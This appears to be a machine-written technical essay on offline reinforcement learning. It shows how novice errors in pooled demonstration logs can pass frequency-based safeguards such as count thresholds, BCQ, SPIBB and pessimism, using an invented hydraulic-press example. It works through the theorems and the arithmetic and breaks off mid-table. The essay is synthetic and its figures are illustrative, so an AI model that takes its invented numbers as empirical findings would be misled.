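# How Novice Errors in Pooled Demonstrations Pass Frequency-Based Safety Checks

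## Pooled logs and safeguards that trust frequent actions

Offline reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a decision-making system on a fixed log of what people or older programs did and what happened next. The system must learn to act as well as possible, preferably better than the people or programs in the log, without trying anything out during training. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, list medical treatment, dialogue with customers and robotics as likely uses. In medicine, this approach avoids having a half-trained system experiment on patients.

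A well-known weakness of learning from logs is that the system has to extrapolate to actions nobody took. The usual fix is to restrict it to actions that appear often enough in the log. But many logs combine records from several people, some of whom are beginners or tired. If they repeat a mistake often enough, it will pass the frequency check as easily as good practice does.

### One press, three operators

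In an invented example, two veterans and a trainee work shifts on a hydraulic press that stamps metal sheets, and a computer records every step. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, including where the ram is and whether a sheet has jammed. The *action* is what the operator does in that state. After a jam, an operator can lock out the power and free the sheet by hand, reverse the ram, or reach past the guard with the power still on.

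The *reward* is a number that measures success, here the output of good parts. A *cost* is a separate number that measures harm or rule-breaking, such as an injury or a tripped guard switch. A log need not include costs. The usual mathematical description of the problem, the Markov decision process, has no cost in Levine and colleagues' version. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

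A *policy* is a rule for acting, usually written π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s. The *behavior policy* is whatever policy produced the log. Each operator is a *demonstrator*, a person whose recorded actions serve as training data, and a log that merges their records without separating them is a *pooled log*. The simplest way to use a pooled log is *behavior cloning*, which learns to predict the recorded action in each state and copies it. Offline reinforcement learning goes further by estimating the *value* of each action, the total future reward the learner can expect after taking it, and preferring actions with high value.

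Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) point out in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* that most imitation methods fail on mediocre demonstrations, whereas value-based learning can in principle use data of any quality. A factory with logs from a veteran and a trainee therefore has a reason to use both.

### Why learners stay near the data

Most of these methods calculate values by working backwards. The value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the state that follows:

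Q(s,a) = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)

Here Q is the estimated value, r the reward, γ the discount factor and s′ the next state. The maximum causes the problem because it covers every possible action a′, including those that nobody took in s′. The log holds no evidence about those actions, so their estimated values depend on how the neural network happens to extrapolate.

Such guesses can err in either direction, but taking the maximum favors the ones that err upwards. Suppose ten unrecorded actions are all really worth 5, and the guesses miss by up to 2 either way. The largest guess will probably be near 7. The learner then uses that inflated figure to estimate the value of the state before, and the error spreads back through the log. A learner that could act would try the action, get 5, and revise its estimate, but one with only a fixed log can't make that correction.

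Fujimoto and colleagues call this *extrapolation error*, and their experiments show how much it hurts performance. They trained a standard algorithm on three logs from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, each covering a million steps. The first log came from a deliberately noisy agent and covered a wide range of behavior. The second grew while the agent producing it was learning, so that agent and the offline learner ran the same algorithm on the same data, but only the first chose the actions. The third came from a trained expert. The offline learner did much worse than the agent that had supplied the data on all three logs. Even with the expert log, it soon drifted to actions that the expert would not have taken, because the network had assigned them optimistic values.

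More data does not reliably fix the problem. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which performance first rose and then collapsed as training went on, and larger logs generally failed to prevent the collapse. They propose keeping the learned policy close to the behavior policy. If the learner evaluates only actions that resemble the recorded ones, the ordinary theory of prediction should apply and errors should stop accumulating. They also note that if the behavior policy is poor, every policy close to it may be far worse than the best one the data could yield.

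This is a good argument, but it concerns only the accuracy of an estimate. It justifies avoiding actions that nobody recorded, without showing that the recorded ones are harmless.

### How the safeguards decide

A *frequency-based safeguard* is any rule that permits an action because it is common in the log. These safeguards differ mostly in how they measure "common".

An *absolute count threshold* lets the learner change how often it takes an action in a state only if the log contains that state-action pair at least a fixed number of times. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduced SPIBB, an algorithm that uses this rule and copies the probability from the existing policy for rarer pairs.

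A *relative probability threshold* compares an action with the most common action in the same state and drops it if the ratio is too small. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, use this rule in the discrete version of batch-constrained Q-learning, or BCQ. They first train a behavior-cloning model G on the log, and then let the learner choose the action with the highest estimated value among those that satisfy

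G(a|s) / max over â of G(â|s) > τ

Tests of BCQ on Atari games used τ = 0.3, so the learner considered only actions more than 30 percent as likely as the most likely one. Setting τ to 0 removes the rule and leaves ordinary Q-learning, while setting it to 1 reduces the method to imitation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that if the demonstrators never took the best action in some state, BCQ cannot find it there, however large the log.

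A *support constraint* permits every action that the behavior policy takes with more than zero probability, and forbids the rest. It is deliberately the most permissive of these rules. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that constraints which also pull the learner toward the behavior policy's probabilities can keep it on common but poor actions when the good ones are rare. Ignoring those probabilities lets the learner choose rare good actions, but also rare bad ones.

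A *penalty for low counts* forbids nothing and instead subtracts from each action's estimated value an amount that shrinks as the count grows. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula for the simplest case, a single decision with A possible actions:

penalty = √( 2 log(4A/δ) / N(a) )

N(a) is the number of times action a appears, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. The learner picks the action with the highest average reward after the deduction. Researchers call this *pessimism*. Learners that can act use optimism instead, raising uncertain values to encourage collection of the missing data.

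When actions are continuous, like the force on a lever, exact repeats are rare, and a *density filter* does the job of a threshold. It estimates how densely the recorded actions cluster around a proposed action and permits that action if the density exceeds a cutoff. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) warn in *Supported Value Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this requires an extremely precise density estimate, and that density is hardest to estimate for actions outside the data, which the filter is meant to catch.

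Frequency can also affect value estimates. Mao and colleagues analyze conservative Q-learning, a popular method that lowers an action's value when the learned policy takes it more often than it appears in the log, and raises it when the policy takes it less often. Suppose the learner has found a good action that makes up a tenth of the log, and now takes it nine times out of ten. The method lowers that action's value and raises the value of the bad action that fills the rest of the log. In a small maze with data from a random policy, conservative Q-learning failed to settle on a good route, while their method, which penalizes only actions outside the data's support, found the best route the data allowed.

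### What pooling does to the frequencies

All of these rules need a behavior policy or a count, and a pooled log supplies only one of each per state. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues say openly that they sometimes write a collection of behavior policies as a single one, for simplicity of notation. The single policy that results is an average:

π_pool(a|s) = Σ_k w_k(s) π_k(a|s)

π_k is the policy of demonstrator k. The weight w_k(s) is that person's share of the recorded visits *to state s*, and it can differ a great deal from their share of the whole log. The reason is simple counting. The number of times action a appears in state s is the sum, over demonstrators, of how often each was in s multiplied by how often each then took a. Dividing by all visits to s gives the formula.

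A novice who supplies a small share of a pooled log can supply most of its entries for a particular state, because people who make mistakes spend more time in the states those mistakes lead to. Suppose the press log has 10,000 entries, 8,000 from the veterans and 2,000 from the trainee. The trainee causes 160 of the 200 jams by feeding sheets in crookedly, then reaches past the guard after half of them and locks out the power after the other half. The veterans lock out the power after nine in ten of their jams and otherwise reverse the ram, which we assume also clears the jam without putting a hand near the die. The trainee's weight in the jam state is 160/200 = 0.8, so the pooled probability of reaching past the guard is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.

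| After a jam | Lock out power | Reverse ram | Reach past guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times in the log | 116 | 4 | 80 |
| Pooled probability | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Count threshold of 50 | permitted | left to existing policy | permitted |
| Ratio to most common action, cutoff 0.3 | 1.00, permitted | 0.03, dropped | 0.69, permitted |
| Support constraint | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Penalty for low counts (δ = 0.05) | 0.31 | 1.66 | 0.37 |

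If the weight had been the trainee's share of the whole log, 0.2, the pooled probability would have been 0.10 and the ratio 0.12, and BCQ's rule would have dropped the action. An engineer who expects beginners' habits to have little effect because beginners wrote only a fifth of the log is using the wrong weight.

The penalty also makes little difference here. If rewards run from 0 to 1, reaching past the guard might average 0.9, because the line restarts quickly, and locking out the power might average 0.7. After the deduction they score 0.53 and 0.39, so the learner reaches past the guard. Reversing the ram could average a perfect 1 and still score below zero. These numbers are invented, so they don't show whether real trainees repeat one mistake this often, but they do show that none of these rules can distinguish the trainee's habit from the veterans'.

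*Mitigating Constraint Conflict in Offline RL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes pooled data from several behavior policies as common in practice. The paper focuses on conflicting demonstrations that pull the learner toward an ineffective average. On the press, however, harm can occur without averaging, because the learner can select the trainee's action itself.

Relying on frequent actions is most justified when the demonstrators are good. Chen, Chi and colleagues explain that when an expert-quality behavior policy produced the log, the frequent state-action pairs are the ones where the decisions were good, so emphasizing them helps. But in the jam state of the press log, four fifths of the records come from the person who knows least about jams.

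### Three meanings of "safe"

Laroche and colleagues call safety in reinforcement learning an "overloaded term". On the press, at least, its meanings come apart quickly.

An action may be safe in the sense that its effects are *well estimated*, and counts measure this kind of safety. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) describes SPIBB's threshold as the minimum number of samples for a state-action pair to be "well-known", and *More for Less* (2023) labels the pairs that fall short as unknown. For example, eighty records of reaching past the guard give a fair estimate of how many parts that habit yields.

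A policy may be considered safe if it is *no worse than the baseline*, the existing policy that it has to match or improve on. Laroche and colleagues aim to ensure, with high probability, that the new policy's expected total reward falls no more than a small margin below the baseline's. Because this criterion compares only the policies' overall expected reward, a new policy can pass even if it injures operators as often as the old one, or more often if injuries don't reduce the reward.

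An action may also be safe in the ordinary sense that it does no harm. Checking this requires a record of harm that covers enough attempts for rare accidents to show up. If reaching past the guard crushes a hand once in 500 attempts, a log of 80 attempts will contain no such accident about 85 percent of the time.

A frequent mistake is not always a problem. If the reward deducts enough for injuries, and the log includes those injuries, then many records of the mistake help, because they show how bad the action is. Bad actions can also be very common without invalidating the guarantee that Chen, Chi and colleagues give for pessimism in a single decision. That guarantee depends on how often the log contains the best action, though "best" here means the action with the highest reward.

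The failure comes from treating a well-estimated action as a harmless one. When a trainee repeats a dangerous shortcut often enough, the log contains many examples of it, and the safeguard correctly admits it as an action whose reward the learner can estimate. Someone then takes "in-distribution" to mean "safe to use", and the learner, which is rewarded only for output, chooses the shortcut because it is fast.

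## Theory: what a count threshold certifies

In another state of the same invented press, a finished part has stuck to the die. The log contains 500 visits to this state, 350 by experienced operators and 150 by novices. Operators can stop the press and lift the part out with tongs (action A), blow it loose with compressed air (B), reach in by hand with the power on (C), or pry it off with a steel bar, which often scratches the die (D). Only C can injure anyone. Experienced operators never choose C, but novices choose it in 10 percent of their visits, so we expect about 15 records of it. Novices make 30 percent of the visits, so C's pooled probability is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 percent.

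### How a bigger log lets the error through

Fifteen is the expected number of records of C, but the actual number will vary. If each of the 500 visits has an independent 3 percent chance of ending in C, the log will hold at least ten records of C, and C will meet a count threshold of 10, with probability about 0.93. With 100 visits and the same 3 percent chance, the expected number is three, and fewer than one log in a thousand will reach ten.

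| Visits to the state | Expected records of C | Probability of at least 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.0009 |
| 250 | 7.5 | 0.22 |
| 500 | 15 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 30 | above 0.9999 |

The novices behave the same way in every row. C passes in the larger logs only because the factory recorded for longer. A fixed threshold makes sense as a rule about estimation, since thirty records support a better estimate than three. But it becomes a weaker screen against bad habits as data comes in, because any action that people keep taking will eventually pass it.

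The penalty for low counts has the same weakness, but it takes more data to appear. Suppose C averages 0.9 and A 0.7, with rewards from 0 to 1 as before. With 15 records of C and 400 of A, the one-decision formula subtracts 0.88 from C and 0.17 from A, so A scores much higher. C scores higher if the log is 13 times as large and the same people make the same mistakes.

A relative threshold doesn't get easier to pass as the log grows, because more records only make the estimated ratio more precise. If A makes up 80 percent of the records, C's ratio is 0.03/0.80, or about 0.04, far below BCQ's cutoff of 0.3, so the rule rejects C. It would do so however operators divided the other 97 percent among the three remaining actions, because the most common of these must have at least 32 percent.

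Now suppose that in some state novices make 90 percent of the visits and choose C 40 percent of the time. The pooled probability of C is 0.36. The other actions share the remaining 0.64, so C's ratio is at least 0.56 and the rule admits it. With four actions, a cutoff of 0.3 always rejects an action whose pooled probability is below about 9 percent and always admits one above about 23 percent. Between those figures, whether the rule admits an action depends on how people spread their other choices. The rule therefore works well against mistakes that are rare in a given state, but can fail where novices write most of the records.

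Keeping the learner near well-supported actions is still a common strategy, according to *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026). Most such methods lack a proof about the policy they produce, but SPIBB has one, so it is the best example of what a count can certify.

### How SPIBB turns counts into a policy

The algorithm of Laroche and colleagues needs a log, a baseline policy π_b and a threshold N∧. It works as follows.

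1. Count the records of each action in each state and build a model of the press from them. In the model, the probability of moving to a given next state is the share of recorded attempts that ended there, and the reward for an action is its recorded average.
2. Put every state-action pair with fewer than N∧ records into the *bootstrapped set*.
3. For each pair in that set, copy the baseline's probability, so that π(a|s) = π_b(a|s).
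4. In each state, add up the probability that the baseline gives to all the other actions, and assign the whole sum to whichever of them has the highest estimated value.
5. Recalculate the values under the new policy and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

In the press example, the existing "policy" is a group of people, so we use their pooled average as the baseline. Suppose the reward measures only output, the threshold is 10, and the log has exactly the expected 15 records of C. The last column shows a variant discussed below.

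| Action | Records | Baseline | Estimated value | SPIBB | Variant that may drop rare actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, tongs | 400 | 0.80 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| B, compressed air | 80 | 0.16 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| C, reach in by hand | 15 | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| D, steel bar | 5 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0 |

SPIBB raises C from 3 percent to 99 percent. D has the worst estimated value of the four, but because it has only five records, SPIBB leaves it at 1 percent, the rate at which people did it. So the algorithm keeps rare errors at their pooled rate and can make frequent ones more common.

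In the 100-visit log, C would have about three records, so it would fall into the bootstrapped set too. SPIBB would then keep the probability of choosing C at 3 percent, no matter how good or bad C looked. That is less dangerous than choosing C 99 percent of the time, but still worse than an experienced operator, who never chooses it.

Copying an average also changes how errors are distributed across runs. Suppose a production run passes through 20 states like this one, with one person working each run and the same proportions throughout. Novices work 30 percent of the logged runs, and each novice has an 88 percent chance of doing C at least once in 20 states, so about 26 percent of logged runs contain the error. A learner that does C 3 percent of the time in every state will do it at least once in 46 percent of its runs. The log and the learner both average 0.6 errors per run, but the learner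 spreads its errors over runs that experienced operators would have completed without any.

*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) makes this point in general form, using a simulated corridor where experts supply a fifth of the data. Some demonstrators are safe at every step and others are not, so the recorded actions are correlated across steps. A policy that chooses separately in each state cannot reproduce that correlation.

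### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem concerns ρ, the expected total reward of a policy from the starting state. Let M* be the real press and M̂ the model built from the log. With probability at least 1 − δ,

ρ(π, M*) ≥ ρ(π_b, M*) − ζ

where

ζ = (4·V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (2/N∧) · log( 2|S||A|·2^|S| / δ ) ) − [ ρ(π, M̂) − ρ(π_b, M̂) ]

V_max is the largest possible total reward in absolute value, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The first term covers estimation error and shrinks as the threshold N∧ rises. The bracket is the improvement the model predicts, which counts in the new policy's favor.

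The proof depends on copying. Every policy that SPIBB may choose takes the bootstrapped actions at exactly the baseline's rate, so Laroche and colleagues can treat those actions as part of the environment, like the chance of a power cut. The learner then chooses only among actions with at least N∧ records, where a standard inequality limits the gap between the model and the real press. If that gap is at most ε for each such action, it can distort the value of one policy by at most 2ε·V_max/(1 − γ). The theorem compares two policies, so the bound doubles to 4ε·V_max/(1 − γ).

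This is a real result about estimates, but it has no term for harm or for who produced the records. In the stuck-part state, the baseline earns an average of 0.685 and the new policy 0.893, if we ignore what happens later. By the theorem's measure, the new policy is a clear improvement, even though it puts a hand into a live press 99 times in 100. Laroche and colleagues don't claim that the theorem rules this out. They list several meanings of safety and address only uncertainty about the environment's parameters.

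The guarantee is only that the new policy will perform about as well as the average of everyone in the log. A factory that would otherwise assign its experienced operators to the job has no guarantee that the policy will match them.

### Dropping rare actions, softer limits and an unknown baseline

Laroche and colleagues also test a variant that may lower the probability of a rare action but may not raise it. In the table above, it removes D, whose five records look bad. This seems a more sensible way to treat a novice's occasional blunder, and it usually performed better in their experiments, on safety as well as reward. But the guarantee no longer applies, because the proof can treat a poorly known action as part of the environment only if the policy can't change that action's rate. The variant also acts on estimates from very few records. If the three records of C in a small log all went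 well, it would keep C at 3 percent, and if the five records of a good action happened to go badly, it would drop that action.

The hard cutoff is questionable because nine records provide nearly the same evidence as ten. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* instead multiplies the change in each action's probability by that action's uncertainty and requires the sum in each state to stay within a limit ε. This lets the learner make small changes to rare actions, while large changes to common actions add little to the sum.

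This wouldn't do much to restrain C. For example, a problem might have 25 states and four actions, with ε = 1 and δ = 1, the settings that worked best in one later test. Under the simpler of the paper's two uncertainty formulas, moving all 80 percentage points from A to C would then use about 0.8 of the budget. Fifteen records of C are therefore enough to allow the shift, even though C is dangerous.

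The original paper presented this method as provably safe, but *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) shows that the proof fails. The proof assumes that the expected uncertainty at the next step is less than 1/γ times the present uncertainty. In the counterexample, a single state leads to one of n final states with equal probability. The records from the first state divide among the final states, so the average uncertainty there is at least √n times as large. With γ = 0.95, the assumption allows growth by a factor of about 1.05, but two final states already give a factor of at least 1.41. The 2022 paper repairs the proof by adding a condition to the algorithm.

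For human data, the more pressing difficulty is that nobody can write down the baseline. A factory knows what its operators did, not the probabilities behind it. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, take up this case, with dialogue systems, medicine and crop management as examples. They estimate the baseline by simple division:

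π̂_b(a|s) = N(s,a) / N(s)

In a pooled log, this is exactly the pooled behavior policy, which includes every novice's habit at its recorded frequency. In an unvisited state, the formula gives each action the same probability, so C has a 25 percent chance on the press.

The theorem survives with a larger tolerance. The extra term is

(2·R_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (3|S||A| + 4·log(1/δ′)) / (2N) )

where R_max is the largest single reward, δ′ controls the added chance of failure, and N is the number of *trajectories*, meaning complete recorded runs. To keep this extra term below 0.1 with 25 states, four actions, a maximum reward of 1, a discount of 0.95 and δ′ = 0.05, the log would need about 25 million separate runs.

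Results in simulation were much better than that bound suggests. On a helicopter navigation task with 3,000 recorded steps, SPIBB beat the true baseline in 93 percent of trials when Simão and colleagues supplied that baseline, and in 51 to 58 percent when it used an estimate. With 10,000 steps, these rates rose to 99 percent and 93 to 97 percent. An ordinary deep learner almost never beat the baseline with the smaller log. But one fixed program produced these logs, so they don't mix data from skilled and unskilled people.

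### Eight million records

How many records would it take for the guarantee to mean something? A formula that Laroche and colleagues take from earlier work gives the number needed when every state-action pair must meet the threshold:

N∧ = ( 8·V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) ) · log( 2|S||A|·2^|S| / δ )

For a small problem with 25 states, four actions, a discount of 0.95, a maximum value of 1, a tolerance ζ of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the fraction is 8/(0.01 × 0.0025), or 320,000, and the logarithm is 25.6. The threshold is therefore about 8.2 million records *for each action in each state*. If we give no credit for predicted improvement, SPIBB's own theorem has 32 in place of 8, which raises the threshold to 32.8 million. Even at the lower threshold, an action with a pooled probability of 3 percent would need about 273 million visits to the state to qualify. If parts stuck 500 times a year, this would take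 over half a million years.

*More for Less* lowers the required count by rewriting the environment so that each action has at most two possible outcomes at a time, which removes the term 2^|S|. The count then grows logarithmically with the number of states instead of almost linearly. But for the problem above, the paper's closed formula still gives about 18 million, and the paper calls numbers of this size infeasible in practice.

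Researchers therefore choose the threshold by trial. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) describes how to compute the threshold for a given tolerance and confidence, but *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it is typically a hyperparameter, a setting that the engineer picks. The values are tiny by comparison:

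| Work | Thresholds used or tested |
|---|---|
| Laroche and colleagues, 25-state grid | 5 to 100 |
| Scholl and colleagues, two simulated tasks | 7 and 10 |
| Simão and colleagues, finite problems | 7 |
| Simão and colleagues, helicopter | 3, or 1 with the smaller log |

Scholl and colleagues compare tuned and theoretical thresholds on a simulated river, where a boat earns more the closer it drifts to a waterfall without going over. Tuning gave a threshold of 7, while the theoretical formula gave 1,832,114. (Using their stated inputs, the formula gives about 2.07 million, which barely affects the comparison.) They left SPIBB out of their test of the guarantees because it would only return the existing policy at such a high threshold.

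The test of the repaired soft method used a tolerance of 8 points. The baseline earned 29.5, so the guaranteed minimum was 21.5. A boat that steers at random earns 20.7, so even a valid proof can guarantee little more than random steering achieves.

For the 25-state problem with a threshold of 10, the allowance for estimation error in SPIBB's theorem is 181. Total rewards in that problem range from −1 to 1, so no policy can lose more than 2. At the thresholds people use in practice, the theorem therefore does not rule out any possible loss.

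The factory can hardly have both the guarantee and the improvement. At the theoretical threshold, all four actions on the stuck part fall into the bootstrapped set, so SPIBB returns the operators' average, with C at 3 percent. At a threshold of 10, SPIBB can raise C to 99 percent, but with no meaningful guarantee even about reward.

A low threshold can still be useful. Laroche and colleagues ran 100,000 trials on a grid of 25 squares where moves sometimes go astray, and averaged the results of the worst 1 percent. Ordinary learning from the log sometimes produced terrible policies even when the log was very large, because some actions appeared in it only once or twice and the learner relied on their lucky results. SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline, apart from slight failures when the threshold was low and the log held only ten runs. This is good evidence that thresholds stop a learner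 from acting on flukes. But the researchers could see which threshold worked by checking each policy against the real environment, which a factory with only a log can't do.

### Fifteen records from one person

So far we have treated each record of C as independent evidence. Suppose instead that ten novices make 15 visits each, and that the overall rate of 10 percent arises because one novice in ten in the wider population always does C while the others never do. The expected number of records is still 15, but the count is now always a multiple of 15. There is a 35 percent chance that none of the ten has the habit, so the probability of reaching a threshold of 10 falls from 0.93 to 0.65. When the count does reach the threshold, there is a good chance that all the records come from one novice.

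Perhaps this novice is unusually quick and always reaches in just after the ram has risen. Fifteen good outcomes would then mostly reflect that person's technique, and would be weak evidence of what happens when anyone else, or a robot arm, does the same thing. Statisticians often correct for this by dividing the count by 1 + (n − 1)r, where n is the number of records from one person and r measures how alike that person's results are. With 15 records and r = 0.5, the effective number is 1.9. C would fail a threshold of 10 on that figure, but the rule uses only the raw count.

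The theory accounts for part of this problem. Simão and colleagues point out that their bound depends on the number of runs because even a huge number of steps can leave a lot of uncertainty if they come from only a few runs. One of the bounds that Scholl and colleagues use likewise requires independent returns. But treating runs as independent overstates the evidence when the same person worked twenty of them. Counting distinct demonstrators is an alternative, but it would not help with a mistake that many novices share.

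### The case that frequent errors help

A good reply to much of this is that a learner can identify bad actions only if somebody took them. On this view, the dangerous errors are those that people make once or twice, and a novice who repeats a mistake supplies the data the learner needs to avoid it.

The press example supports this if the reward penalizes harm. Suppose C injures someone in 20 percent of uses, and the reward deducts 5 for each injury. C's true average is 0.9 − 0.2 × 5, or −0.1, far below A's 0.7. With three records of C, the chance of no injury is 51 percent, and in that case an unrestricted learner would estimate C's average at 0.9 and choose it. With 15 records, the chance of no injury falls to 3.5 percent, and a single injury lowers C's average to 0.57, below A's. With 150 records, the learner would practically never choose C.

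Passing the threshold also helps SPIBB here. Once C has ten records, the algorithm no longer has to copy it at 3 percent and can cut it to zero, which it usually does. Raising the threshold or deleting some of the novices' records would keep the error in the policy or hide the evidence against it.

An experiment by Laroche and colleagues suggests the same. They replaced the baseline's data on the grid with data from a policy that moved at random, which must have made far more bad moves than any novice would. Ordinary learning had been unreliable even with very large logs of the baseline's data, but it became safe with 100 recorded runs of the random policy, because that policy had tried every action often enough to expose the bad ones. SPIBB was not completely safe on the smallest random logs when its threshold was 10 or less.

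The argument is right about estimation, but it depends on the average reward recorded for C approaching the reward the learner will actually get from doing C. This condition holds automatically on the grid, because only reaching the goal matters, the position is the whole state, and nobody steps in to help. In a workplace, it can fail in at least four ways.

### Four exceptions

*The reward leaves out the harm.* If the reward counts only good parts, C averages 0.9 whether or not anyone gets hurt. More records make that estimate more precise and increase the learner's confidence in C. More data and better statistics can't fix this, because the estimate is correct. The factory has to measure injuries and take them into account when choosing a policy. *SNPL* (2025), for example, places separate requirements on "guardrail" outcomes and returns the baseline when no candidate policy meets them,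 though it can't protect against injuries that go unrecorded.

*A supervisor corrects the error.* Novices rarely work alone. Suppose an experienced operator stands by the press and hits the emergency stop in time to prevent a share s of the injuries that C would otherwise cause. The average reward in the log is then

0.9 − (1 − s) × 0.2 × 5 = s − 0.1

If the supervisor prevents more than 80 percent of accidents, C looks better than A. At 90 percent, C averages 0.8. This is a correct estimate of the value of reaching into a live press while someone else watches the ram, but if the factory runs the learned policy without a supervisor, C's average falls back to −0.1.

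The reward here includes injuries, and every entry in the log is accurate. SPIBB's theorem still doesn't help, because it describes the environment that produced the log, and that environment included a supervisor. Careful workplaces may be the worst affected, since the better they protect their trainees, the more harmless the trainees' mistakes appear.

*The recorded state omits what made the action dangerous.* Suppose the brake that holds up the ram is worn in half of all visits. Operators can hear the wear, but the computer doesn't record it. C injures someone 40 percent of the time when the brake is worn and never when it is good, which gives the same 20 percent overall. Even novices listen before they reach in, so 14 of the 15 records of C come from visits with a good brake.

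The expected injury rate in those records is only 2.7 percent, and C's expected average is about 0.77, which is enough to beat A. The learner can't hear the brake, so it will reach in on every visit, half the time under a worn brake, and earn −0.1 on average. With more records of the same behavior, C's recorded average would converge on 0.77.

The count is also misleading. If the computer had recorded the brake's condition, the log would hold 14 records of C with a sound brake and one with a worn brake, and a threshold of 10 would have put the dangerous pair into the bootstrapped set. Because the log merges the two situations, records from the safe one count toward the threshold for the dangerous one. Researchers have extended safe policy improvement to partly observed states, as *More for Less* notes, but the standard theorem assumes that the recorded state contains everything relevant.

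*The harm is too rare to appear.* Suppose C injures someone in 2 percent of uses, with a deduction of 50 each time. The true average is again −0.1. The chance that 15 records contain no injury is 0.98 to the power of 15, or 0.74. In about three logs out of four, C therefore has a recorded average of 0.9, passes the threshold of 10, and receives 99 percent of the probability under SPIBB.

Fifteen clean records are weak evidence because, at 95 percent confidence, they are compatible with an injury rate as high as 18 percent. If the true rate were 2 percent, the log would need 149 records of C to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one injury. That is more than any threshold in the table above and would take about 5,000 visits to the state. Of the four exceptions, this is the only one that a longer log can fix, but those 149 records would include three injuries on average.

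## Theory: guarantees that assume the demonstrations are safe

SPIBB's theorem has no term for harm. Some other results do guarantee that a policy learned from a log will avoid harm, but they assume that the demonstrations were safe. The guarantee follows quite easily from that assumption, but if the assumption is false, the same mathematics can certify a novice's dangerous habit as safe.

### A hidden constraint to stay near the data

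*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) reports that many offline learners behaved well even when trained on plainly wrong rewards. For example, a simulated hopper learned to move forward without falling even though every reward in its training data was zero.

Their explanation is that pessimism reaches back from later steps. An action that leads to an unrecorded situation several steps later inherits that situation's low value, so the learner avoids it now. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves this problem, even though nobody wrote the constraint into it:

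maximize the expected total of r̃, subject to (expected total of c_μ) ≤ 0

Here r̃ is the logged reward, which may be wrong, and μ is the distribution of recorded state-action pairs. The cost c_μ(s,a) is 1 if the pair lies outside the support of μ and 0 otherwise. The constraint therefore requires the learner to stay within the data, a tendency Li and colleagues call a "survival instinct".

Pessimistic learning differs from behavior cloning because it considers whole runs rather than single moves. In one illustration, an agent on a grid has to reach a key without touching lava, and the recording stops early whenever an agent touches the lava. Behavior cloning fails on this log because each of its moves can resemble the data while the sequence leads to a point where the recording stops. A pessimistic learner solves the task with zero, random or negated rewards, because only the runs that reach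 the key continue indefinitely.

The safety part of the theorem bounds the chance of leaving the data:

(1 − γ) · Σ_t γ^t · P(the policy has left the data by step t) ≤ O(ι)

The left side is an average over time that weights early steps most. The right side is a constant times ι, which shrinks toward zero as the log grows and the learner becomes more pessimistic. Li and colleagues add two premises to turn this into a statement about harm. The log must cover only safe states, and at least one safe policy must stay within the log. The learned policy will then, with high probability, visit only safe states, whatever the reward is.

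### The premise that a novice breaks

A policy can reach an unsafe state in two ways, so

P(unsafe) ≤ P(leaves the data) + P(reaches an unsafe state that is in the data)

The theorem makes the first term small. The second term is zero if the log covers only safe states, but that premise fails when a novice puts a hand under the ram. The other premise still holds because the experienced operators' records contain a safe policy, but nothing in the theorem now leads the learner to choose that policy over an unsafe one.

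In the stuck-part state on the invented press, all four actions appear in the log, so all four have c_μ = 0. A policy that reaches in by hand every time therefore satisfies the hidden constraint. If the reward counts only output, it is also the best policy.

Strictly speaking, a single novice with a tiny chance of reaching in would break the premise, because support includes every action with a probability above zero. On a finite log, pessimism usually still discourages an action that someone tried once, but like the penalty for low counts, it stops doing so when people repeat the action.

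Li and colleagues describe the premise as "very mild". Their argument is reasonable, since the premise doesn't require safe demonstrators and an engineer can delete the unsafe states before training. But the engineer has to recognize those states. Suppose the press has no sensor for hands and its log records only "part stuck" and then "part free". Neither state looks dangerous, so the log seems to satisfy the premise, and the theorem then guarantees only that the policy visits states with those labels.

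Li and colleagues also caution that offline learning may go wrong even with the correct reward if the bias in the data runs against what the user wants. Their other result, that a correct reward is sufficient by itself, assumes that the log covers everything the best policy would do. A log from a night shift staffed only by trainees might contain no use of the tongs, and then no reward could teach the learner to use them. Li and colleagues add that relabeling the data with a different reward can't easily correct this kind of bias.

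### Sixteen thousand agents

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms: two that are provably pessimistic (ATAC and PSPI), two popular methods (IQL and CQL), and the decision transformer, which predicts actions from past sequences. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. The tasks included controlling three simulated walking robots and doing 15 jobs with a robot arm.

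These are the average scores for ATAC on two of the walking robots, on a scale where an expert scores about 100:

| Log | Policies that made the log | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium skill | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, several policies | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
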